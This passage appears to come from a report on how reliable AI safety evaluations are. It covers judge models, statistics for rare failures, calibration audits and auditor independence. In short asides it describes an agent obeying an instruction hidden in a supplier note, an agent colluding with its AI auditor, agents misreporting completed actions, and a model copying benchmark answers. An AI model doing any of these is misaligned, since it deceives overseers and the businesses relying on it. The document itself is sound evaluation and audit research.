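A second assessor then rescored two of the projects, KServe and vLLM, from the listed files. Of the 30 pairs of scores, 18 (60%) matched exactly and 29 (96.7%) were within one point. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41, and it rose to 0.58 or 0.73 under two weightings that penalize near misses less. Half of the exact matches were zeros, where both assessors had found nothing to credit. The largest disagreement was over KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other scored 2. The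 assessors tended to disagree where documents described a practice but no file showed that it was enforced.

To settle a disagreement, the two assessors review the same evidence again and keep the lower score if it remains ambiguous. This rule errs towards overstating danger and gives projects a reason to publish clearer evidence. It makes the outcome more predictable but does not make either assessor more accurate. The rule's effect is also hard to see in the results. The baseline scores for both projects match the first assessor's throughout, including five that the second assessor had put lower, so either the second review upheld the first assessor every time or the results do not reflect that review.

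Huang and colleagues expect one-point disagreements to have little effect on the final levels. That may be too optimistic, since 7 of the 12 disagreements were between 0 and a higher score, and a 0 for a core mitigation raises feasibility to its maximum. Running the rules on both sets of scores would show whether the disagreements changed the final levels here.

An outsider can recompute these results, trace each score to a file, and dispute individual entries, but the choice of rules is still a judgement. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all five projects received the worst possible total, 324, even though the files and control scores had not changed. Under the original rules, KServe's total was 198. Huang and colleagues put such choices into a versioned policy file, where a critic can at least find them. The scores may still not track security, since the evidence list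 allows an assessor to credit access control on the basis of a project's README, its introductory text file.

### Why a second run may differ

The framework's rules return the same output every time because they involve no language model, but most safety tests do involve one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the seed that fixes the random choices. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got different labels (refusal, partial help or compliance) on different tries. Larger models may be steadier, but Larsen did not test this.

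Small differences between runs grow when a model acts in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents on the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve set-ups. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, after which the agents pursued different solutions. Scores on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, reports a task on which the same model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third.

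Scores can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest token. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, they ranged from 19.8 to 25.2%. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why. The lab sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

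The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the lab rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the fixed version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

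Hardware can also change a score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced this to zero.

The test environment can also change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same model on the same coding tasks with six allowances of computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with the most generous allowance than with the strictest. Fewer crashes explain only part of the difference. Beyond about three times the recommended allowance, the test also became easier, because agents began to solve tasks by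 methods that tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages.

Finally, a company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so outsiders may no longer be testing the same model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) records a published attack on OpenAI's models whose success rate later fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches, which are good for users but prevent outsiders from re-running the original test.

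### Grading the same transcripts again

Re-judging avoids these problems because it repeats only the grading, on fixed transcripts. Larsen had two judge models label about 35,000 responses from two of the tested models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels (κ = 0.62). One marked 5.6% of the responses as full compliance and the other 8.3%. Switching from the first judge to the second would therefore have raised the reported rate by about half, with no change in the tested models' behaviour.

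A single judge can also label identical responses differently. For 154 requests, one of the models gave the same response all five times at temperature 0, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 sets. Some of the model's apparent instability therefore comes from the judge, and only comparing labels on identical transcripts can separate the two effects.

High raw agreement is easy to misread when unsafe outputs are rare. In the invented example, the judge and the human readers gave the same verdict on 990 of the 1,000 transcripts, or 99%. But two assessors who flagged 4 and 12 transcripts at random would agree on about 98.4% on average, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.37. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in real data. One judge gave the same safety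 verdict on translated versions of an answer 98.7% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09. The paper also notes that corrected measures become unstable when nearly every label is the same, so a developer should report both figures.

Judges can disagree without any of them making a mistake. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers in areas such as financial advice as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Other judges accepted most of these answers. The judges had to decide whether each response was safe, but the rubric did not specify whether a model should give advice in these areas.

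Judges agree more on narrower questions. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two judge models gave the same harm score to only 63% of responses, but they agreed with a κ of 0.90 on whether the tested model had complied. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge model and a human who could not see the model's labels assessed whether 185 responses contained usable harmful content, and they agreed with a κ of 0.86.

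### What a developer would have to publish

To let someone else re-run and re-judge the 0.4%, the developer would need to release:

- the exact version of the model, including its numerical precision;
- every prompt in full, with any standing instructions, because rewording a request can change whether a model refuses it;
- the settings, such as temperature, seeds, length limits and batch size, and for agents the tools, memory and time allowed;
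- the complete transcripts, and for agents the final state of the test environment;
- the grading rubric, with the version, instructions and settings of the judge model.

The final state matters because an agent's own account may be wrong. In an example from an Anthropic engineering guide, an agent announces that it has booked a flight, and the test should check the database for the reservation. Larsen's list includes the judge's settings, which are easy to leave out, and shows that one judge ran at a temperature of 1.0, the provider's default, which probably added to its inconsistency.

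If a developer publishes all its test questions, later models may learn them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives such contamination as a reason for dropping a popular coding test. Publishing transcripts about weapons could also be dangerous. A developer could instead publish a sample and give the full set to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, with signed records to show that nobody had altered it. The public would then depend on the reviewer for most of the checking.

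### Whether the test measures the risk

Psychologists call a test's success in measuring what it is supposed to measure its construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and explains that psychologists needed it because they study abstract things, such as personality traits, with noisy tools. "Safety" is abstract in the same way. The argument that repeatability cannot establish validity runs as follows:

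1. A safety score bears on a release decision only if it measures something beyond the test, such as how often the model will cause harm in use.
2. A successful re-run shows that the procedure gives the same number under the same conditions.
3. A procedure can give the same number every time while missing part of what it should measure, or while measuring something else.
4. A re-run repeats that error along with everything else, so agreement between runs cannot expose it.
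5. An exactly reproducible score can therefore measure the wrong thing, and finding out takes evidence from outside the test.

A developer could, without contradiction, reject the first premise and say that 0.4% describes only these 1,000 runs. The developer would then lose the reason for basing a release decision on that number.

The third premise has strong support from coding tests, where ordinary code does the grading and gives the same result each time. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to replace a benchmark it had dropped, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human oversight judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, and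 others accepted incomplete solutions, so re-running the tests would have repeated the same mistakes.

Cursor, which makes coding software, found a different fault in the same benchmark. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the answers, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so Cursor does not seem to have been trying to flatter its product.

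Safety tests can mislead in the same way. Larsen's set of 876 "harmful" requests included 112 about copyright, which had the highest compliance rate of any category, 45.9%. A single rate for the whole set would partly reflect how often a model reproduces copyrighted text, though a reader might assume it was about bombs and hacking. The problem isn't limited to a few careless tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined, tested and scored what they were supposed to measure.

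*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability "necessary but insufficient" for validity and distinguishes several kinds of evidence for validity. For the 0.4%, one would ask three questions: (1) whether the 1,000 situations cover the ways people will use the model, (2) whether the score moves with other measures of unsafe behaviour rather than with something else, such as how often the model refuses, and (3) whether the score predicts incidents after release. The third provides the most convincing evidence, but it arrives too late for the release decision. Calling reliability "necessary" doesn't mean that every answer must come out the same, since a test whose individual runs vary can still have a stable average.

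The main argument for repeatability is that it lets people find where they disagree. Anthropic's study of computing resources began when its scores on a public benchmark failed to match the official leaderboard. Its engineers could trace the mismatch to how strictly each system enforced the memory limits because they had a defined set of tasks and limits to compare. Likewise, if two assessors using Huang and colleagues' framework reach different results, they can find the control and the file responsible, or discover that they agree on the evidence but differ over the policy. OpenAI's reviewers could identify faulty tests only because they could inspect the tasks and the grading code.

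This reply is a stronger argument for publishing the materials than for making every answer identical. Fixing the order of additions made the lab's speed test take about 60% longer, and it would not show whether 1,000 chat questions resemble the messages in a customer's inbox. A developer who can make only one improvement would usually do better to release the transcripts and the rubric, so that others can check the grading and see what the test covered.

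## How much evidence it takes to check a score

Suppose every grade in the invented example is right, so 4 of the 1,000 runs were unsafe. Another 1,000 runs would probably still give a different count, because each set is only a sample of what the model might do. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of samples. For 4 failures in 1,000 runs, the standard exact method gives about 0.11% to 1.02%, so the sample cannot quite rule out a true rate at the release limit.

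### What a count of failures can rule out

A release gate only has to test whether the failure rate is too high. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the rate is at or above the limit, and passes a model only if its results would be unlikely on that assumption. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain four or fewer unsafe runs about 2.9% of the time. A gate that accepts a 5% risk of passing such a model would pass one with four unsafe runs, but a gate that accepts only a 2.5% risk would not. The pipeline in the example instead compares the observed rate directly with 1%, so a model whose true rate is exactly 1% would pass about 46% of the time.

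More runs narrow the interval. With 40 failures in 10,000 runs, the rate is still 0.4%, but the interval shrinks to about 0.29% to 0.54%, well under the limit.

A result of no failures needs its own rule. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero failures in 1,000 runs therefore still allow a rate of up to 0.3%. Supporting a limit of 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Drug researchers also use this rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculates that if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain that after no events among n patients, it would be quite possible to see three among the next n.

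The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 1,000 runs were 200 situations run five times each, and all five runs of a situation always gave the same result, there would be only 200 independent observations, and zero failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. The interval also accounts only for chance, so it does not widen if the testers chose easy situations or the model recognised the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

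Small failure rates matter because people use these models so much. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make an improbable failure certain to happen eventually. At a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day, and even a rate of one in a million means about one. Showing by counting that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

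Attacking the model until it fails takes less work, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Some researchers instead study a related model that fails more often and use the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this with 1,024 labelled outputs. With the same number of labels, ordinary sampling found no failures in most of the original models. However, estimates that reweight the altered model's outputs sometimes fell far below the rate found by counting failures, or far above it when a single rare failure dominated the calculation.

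### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

In practice a judge model supplies the grades, and the share of runs it flags depends on its recall and false-positive rate as well as on the true rate:

flag rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

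Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. In the earlier hypothetical, where the judge caught 3 of 12 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 1 of 988 safe ones, the formula turns 0.4% back into 1.2%. Here is the true rate behind a flag rate of 0.4% for other judges:

| Recall | No false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.2% false positives | 0.4% false positives |
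|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.33% | 1.00% | 0.67% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.67% | 0.50% | 0.33% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.44% | 0.33% | 0.22% | 0% |

The same four flags can come from a model that fails the gate or from one that never misbehaves. Nearly all the runs are safe, so even a false positive rate of 4 in 1,000 would account for the whole score.

Feng and colleagues invert the formula to convert the limit on true failures into a limit on flags. For a judge with 30% recall and no false positives, a true failure rate of 1% corresponds to a flag rate of 0.3%. The invented model's flag rate of 0.4% exceeds that limit even before allowing for chance, which makes the test stricter. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a flag are consistent with a flag rate of up to 0.3%, and so with a true failure rate of up to 1%. If the risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit is set at 5%, only a model with no flags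 in 1,000 runs could pass with this judge.

All this assumes that the judge's error rates are known, and measuring them takes many transcripts. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe transcripts with no false flags, three times as many as the test itself contains. Estimating a recall of 30% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 real failures. If 1.2% of runs are unsafe, human readers would have to read about 6,700 randomly chosen transcripts to find that many. Feng and colleagues lower the flag limit further to account for uncertainty about the judge, which reduces statistical power. They call this loss the "oracle gap" because a tester who knew the exact error rates would avoid it. They warn that the approximations in their method may become imprecise when failures are rare, and their main simulation used a failure limit of 25%, far above 1%.

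Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 machine-graded items and 200 human-labelled ones. The confidence interval calculated from the raw grades almost never contained the true value, while the interval corrected for the judge's errors contained it about 95% of the time.

A practical advantage of the correction is that the labelled set need not contain failures in their natural proportion. A developer can collect or plant 80 failures rather than wait for them, provided that the judge is as likely to catch these as the ones in the test. That condition is easy to break. If the planted failures are more obvious than the natural ones, the measured recall will be too high and the corrected rate too low. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as a response's length or style can change a judge's behaviour between the two sets, and suggest separate corrections for, say, short and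 long responses.

Human labels alone may also give a better estimate of the failure rate than labels combined with a judge. Lee and colleagues compared estimating the failure rate directly from human labels with using the same labels to measure a judge's errors and correct an unlimited supply of its grades. When about half of the items are failures, a moderately good judge improves the estimate. When 1% are failures, a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe items must be right on more than 99% of each to do so. At that failure rate, the limit on false alarms is much stricter than the limit on missed failures. Their condition implies that a judge that never raises a false alarm needs to catch only about 50% of failures, whereas a judge that catches every failure needs a false-positive rate below about 1%, roughly the failure rate itself. On one benchmark of human preferences, none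 of the seven judges they tested was good enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

### Checking how sure the judge is

If a judge is well calibrated, a developer can use its stated confidence to estimate how many mistakes it makes, without human labels. Well calibrated means that verdicts given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Adding up the chance of error the judge states for each verdict then gives a fair estimate of its total mistakes. But someone has to check the calibration first, and *The Verification Tax* (Wang, April 2026) proves limits on how few labels that check can use.

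The quantity to estimate is the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Wang shows that when the test items are a random sample, even the best possible method has a worst-case error proportional to

(Lε / m)^(1/3)

The symbols stand for:

- m, the number of items for which the checker has ground truth;
- ε (epsilon), the share of items on which the model being checked is wrong;
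- L, a cap on how abruptly the gap can change with confidence: between two confidence levels 0.1 apart, the gap can differ by at most 0.1 × L.

The cube root comes from balancing two errors. To measure the gap, the checker sorts the items into B groups of similar confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each. Combining items whose gaps differ causes an error of up to L/B, and having few items in each group causes a random error of about √(εB/m), so adding groups reduces the first error but increases the second. The two are equal when B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and putting that value into either expression gives the formula. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a simple average. The proof that no method does better assumes that most confidence scores lie close to the model's actual accuracy, and it leaves a small logarithmic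 factor unresolved.

For example, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, got 16% of the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU wrong, and Wang estimates L at 1.41. The formula gives a calibration floor of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for accuracy. Differences smaller than the floor could be noise.

Wang's paper does not always use the right floor. It reports that 77% of comparisons between three models on MMLU's 57 subjects are noise, but that figure comes from comparing differences in accuracy with the much higher floor for calibration. With the accuracy floor, 23% of 64 comparisons between older leading models were too close to call or borderline. This is still a reason not to read much into small differences on a leaderboard, though a weaker one than the 77% figure suggests.

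Finding out whether a model is miscalibrated takes far less evidence than measuring by how much. In Wang's analysis, a calibration error as large as the error rate ε becomes detectable at around m × ε = 1, when the sample of m labels is large enough to contain about one mistake. With much smaller samples, the checker will probably see no mistakes, and the data will look the same whether the model is well calibrated or overconfident. Estimating the calibration error to within ε takes about L/ε² labels.

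The invented judge was wrong on 10 of 1,000 transcripts (nine missed and one wrongly flagged), so ε is 1%. If L is 1, detection takes on the order of 100 labelled transcripts and estimation on the order of 10,000. The 1,000 transcripts people read are plenty for detection, since m × ε is 10. But the floor on estimation error is about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the judge's error rate.

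This is what Wang means by saying that better models are harder to audit. With a fixed number of labels, the floor falls as mistakes become rarer, but more slowly than the error rate, so it grows relative to what the checker is trying to measure. If the judge were wrong on only 0.1% of transcripts, detection would take about 1,000 labels and estimation about a million.

**Letting the auditor choose.** An auditor needs far fewer labels if they can select test items according to the model's confidence. In the strategy Wang analyses, the auditor uses half of the labels on evenly spaced confidence levels to learn where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident, then uses the other half to measure the gaps whose direction is now clear. The worst-case error becomes proportional to √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. For the invented judge, the floor falls from about 2.2 points to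 0.3. In tests on three older models with 2,000 labels each, the error was between 0.8 and 0.9 points for all of them, although their estimated values of L differed. The strategy requires a large pool of items whose ground truth somebody can establish and permission to choose among them, neither of which the auditor gets from a developer who hands over a finished set of transcripts.

When one component's output feeds the next, a small change in confidence can grow at each stage of the pipeline. If each of K stages can amplify a change by a factor of L, the whole pipeline can amplify it by up to about L^K, and the number of labels needed rises in the same proportion. For ten stages with L = 2, that worst-case factor is 1,024. Stages that dampen changes reduce the number of labels needed. Wang's one real pipeline, two language models in a row, had an L of 3.05, compared with 1.41 for a single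 model. A stage such as a database search may have no finite L, because a tiny change in the query can bring back a completely different document. In that case, the formula offers no guarantee for a sample of any size.

Checking calibration takes more evidence as an agent gains stages, but estimating its failure rate does not. If someone can tell whether the final outcome of each run was unsafe, 300 clean runs support a 1% upper limit on the failure rate for a ten-stage agent, just as they do for a single model. An auditor who can judge outcomes directly therefore has good reason to count failures instead of checking the agent's confidence.

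### Why machine grades alone guarantee nothing

Those costs all concern checks that use some ground truth. Wang also proves that without any, no amount of computing can bound the calibration error in the worst case. The proof imagines two worlds:

1. A model answers many questions and states 99% confidence every time.
2. In world A, 99% of the answers are right, so the calibration error is 0.
3. In world B, the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but all of them are wrong. The calibration error is 0.99.
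4. A checker who has the questions, answers and confidence levels, but no ground truth, sees identical data in both worlds and so reports the same number, V, in both.
5. The distances from V to 0 and from V to 0.99 add up to at least 0.99. In at least one of the worlds, V is therefore wrong by 0.495 or more.

Wang states the general bound as 1/2 when L is at least 1. The printed proof puts accuracy above confidence in the second world, which fails for a model that is already 99% confident, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Making the model overconfident instead, as here, fixes the proof and hardly changes the bound. The argument also applies to a judge model that sees only the questions and answers, however capable it is, and to a checker who has the model's weights, because the weights are the same in both worlds.

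The mathematics is sound, but the proof applies only if world B, in which the same answer is wrong, is possible. It is impossible for an answer such as 17 × 23 = 391, which a checker can verify by doing the multiplication. The proof therefore doesn't apply to deterministic checks, which establish the truth directly. In other cases, world B is possible but unlikely. A judge with extensive knowledge of chemistry will tend to recognise a dangerous recipe, so its verdict is evidence about the recipe. The proof doesn't account for such knowledge because it includes no assumption linking the judge's signal to the truth.

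In Wang's own data, three models were right more often on MMLU when they were more confident, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. The claim that self-evaluation provides "zero information" is therefore too strong if it means that a judge's opinion is worthless. The proof shows that the opinion comes with no guarantee, and that nobody can tell from the judge's signals alone how closely those signals track correctness.

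The evidence on whether a model's confidence indicates how miscalibrated it is is weaker than Wang's paper suggests. In a table covering three models on five benchmarks, 8 of the 10 reported correlations between confidence and the size of the calibration gap were not statistically significant, but several of these appear to rest on very few data points. Three of the eight are correlations of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give. A sample that small would be unlikely to reveal a relationship even if there was one.

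A defender of unlabelled checks could assume, for instance, that a single number describes how overconfident the model is at every level. That assumption may rule out World B, and the remaining estimate would then need much less evidence. Someone would still need ground truth to find the number and test the assumption.

### A few human labels and many machine grades

A random sample of human-labelled transcripts supplies the missing link, because it shows how often the judge's verdicts match the truth in this particular test. Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods for combining such a sample with a larger set of machine grades. In its simplest form, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set it out, the calculation takes the judge's flag rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled one:

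estimated rate = flag rate on the large set − (flag rate − human rate on the labelled set)

On the 1,000 transcripts that people read, the judge's rate was 0.8 percentage points too low (0.4% instead of 1.2%). Suppose that the developer then runs the model another 20,000 times on situations drawn in the same way, and the judge flags 80 runs, again 0.4%. The estimate is 0.4% + 0.8% = 1.2%. For comparison, imagine a better judge that catches 11 of the 12 unsafe runs with one false alarm, and flags 240 of the 20,000. The approximate 95% intervals are:

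| Evidence | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge alone, 20,000 runs | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 1.2% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| Human labels and original judge | 1.2% | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| Human labels and better judge | 1.2% | 0.9% to 1.5% |

Using the judge's grades alone gives the narrowest interval but the wrong answer, and adding more machine grades would only narrow the interval around the same wrong value. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method and applied it to real data, and in every application the interval from machine predictions alone missed the true value. The combined estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, because the labelled sample measures the bias.

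A poor judge adds very little, though. Twenty thousand grades from the original judge narrow the human-only interval by about 8%, and none of the three intervals that use human labels is narrow enough to show whether the true rate is over 1%. That would take a margin of 0.2 points, which requires about 11,400 human labels without a judge. Unlimited grades from the original judge would reduce that number to roughly 9,500, and unlimited grades from the better judge would reduce it to about 1,900. A refined version of the method weights the judge's grades, and the developer can set the weight near zero if the grades turn out to be uninformative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that with uninformative grades, the number of human labels required is the same as without a judge.

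Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of ground-truth labels needed, and they found smaller reductions in practice. A developer testing its strongest model may not have a more accurate judge, in which case this limit applies.

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older correction in large samples when the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the test. If the developer has deliberately gathered extra failures, Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased, but the older correction remains valid as long as the judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure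 rate and the judge's two error rates together, and keep the error rates within a plausible range calculated from the labelled data. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. When they also split the transcripts into groups by the judge's confidence, their average squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

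The result also depends on which transcripts are labelled. Reading only the four flagged ones would reveal the false alarm but none of the nine misses. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) directs more of the labelling to items the model is unsure about and adjusts the calculation so that the interval remains valid. This helps only if the judge is unsure about the failures it misses. If it passes them with full confidence, someone still needs to label a large random sample of the transcripts it rated safe.

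The labels also have to come from a source other than a similar model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so for most cases the paper measures how well one model agrees with another. Even human labels correct the score only towards the readers' own standard of what is unsafe. A developer that publishes a corrected rate should therefore state how many labels came from people, how it chose the transcripts they read, and what instructions it gave them.

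## What makes an auditor independent

Human readers can correct a judge model's score, but if the developer picks the readers, gives them the transcripts and publishes the result, customers still have only the developer's word. Accountants have worked on the same problem for about a century. Their codes of ethics set a pass-or-fail standard for independence, defined as freedom from interests and relationships that could compromise an auditor's judgement.

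Brundage and colleagues propose rules for applying this standard to frontier AI. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, people who move between the auditing firm and the company should observe a waiting period, and auditing firms should keep consulting separate from auditing. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assessments, gives a reason for the last rule in the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*: a firm that helped design a company's safety controls is a doubtful judge of whether they work.

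### Three grades instead of a yes or no

An auditor could satisfy all these rules and still check a model using another copy of the same model, or rely on logs that the audited company can rewrite. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore replaces the yes-or-no question with three grades, each from 0 to 3. They cover who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system (its "substrate"), and who could have altered the evidence.

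| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Who could alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, tools and hosting | The system itself, which wrote the account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation reviews it | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, who keeps the logs |
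| 2 | A separate organisation, which the audited company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Nobody unnoticed after the record is sealed, but the provider could invent it beforehand |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component in common, and deterministic checks | Only someone who can break the protected hardware |

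The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If either side withholds details of its models, the technology grade cannot exceed 1, because "unknown is not independent". A person who repeats a check by hand earns a 3 for that check because they share no AI components with the audited system, though people and models may still find the same cases hard.

In the invented example, the developer's pipeline runs the judge that produced the 0.4%, so the control grade is 0. Giving the job to a separate internal team would raise it to 1. An outside firm with its own tools and another vendor's judge would get a grade of 2 on both control and technology. But if that firm read transcripts from the developer's ordinary servers, its evidence grade would be 1, and so would its overall grade. Evidence is a particular problem when auditing a frontier developer, because the same company builds the model, operates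 it and keeps the logs.

### The procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the grades with an AI agent that helps a company pay its suppliers. It compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, flags mismatches and drafts findings. Four things might go wrong:

- A supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the agent obeys it by suppressing a flag.
- Someone submits an invoice twice, with different payee details.
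- An operator rewrites the log of flagged cases afterwards.
- The agent and an AI auditor (an AI model that looks for faults in another system's work) secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

In the simplest audit, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions. This audit gets a grade of 0 for each of control, technology and evidence. Nothing connects the statement to what happened, so no one would notice if the log were rewritten.

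The company's internal auditors might instead run a second agent on the provider's logs, using the same model family and the same connections to company data. The grades are then (1, 0, 1), and the overall grade is still 0. The company now has a real audit team, but the hidden instruction that fooled the first agent will probably fool the second, and the operator can still rewrite the logs.

A third arrangement is graded (2, 3, 3). An outside firm repeats the comparison with another vendor's model and with ordinary code. The agent runs in a protected environment that produces an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code ran, and an outside witness keeps a cryptographic hash of the log. The ordinary code finds the duplicate invoice regardless of the models' output, and any change to the log can be detected. The overall grade is 2 because the audited company hires and pays the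 firm.

To compare such arrangements, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault the procurement agent has missed:

| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | (0, 0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal, same-family agent | (1, 0, 1) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
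| External, different technology, attested | (2, 3, 3) | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| External, same model family | (2, 0, 2) | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal, different technology, attested | (1, 3, 3) | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Regulator-appointed, provider's logs | (3, 3, 1) | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These rates come from a formula and from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose and declared, not from measurement. For the internal audit, they assume that 90% of the second agent's misses are common-cause errors, faults that both agents miss for the same reason, so the second agent catches about 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, so about 5.9% of the first agent's misses are both caught and reported (0.6 × 9.9%). Varying the 90% between 80 and 95%, and the 60% between 40 and 80%, gives results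 from 2.0 to 15.7%.

The formula for the 5.9% includes only what the second agent adds, not what the human auditors find themselves, so the figure is not the success rate of internal audit as a whole. A team that checked a sample of invoices by hand would have a higher success rate.

The zeros for the internal audit come from a different assumption, that no auditor can detect a rewritten log or secret coordination without tamper-evident records. This is convincing for the rewritten log but less obvious for coordination, since ordinary logs that nobody has altered might contain suspicious messages between the agents.

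The external audit's 77.3% also depends heavily on the assumption that combining several vendors' models removes nearly all common-cause errors. If the combination did no better than a single model from another vendor, the figure would be 45.8%. The formula also has no term for false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would get a perfect score.

Even with those limits, the comparison gives a reason not to equate "independent" with "external". An outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model family does worse on three of the four faults than an internal team with different technology and attested records. Its detection rate for the hidden instruction is 8.9%, compared with 51.6% for the internal team. The size of that gap depends on the chosen values, but its direction is plausible wherever similar models share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose testing this by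 planting the four faults in real agents and having auditors with different technology grades look for them.

### Why the lowest grade counts

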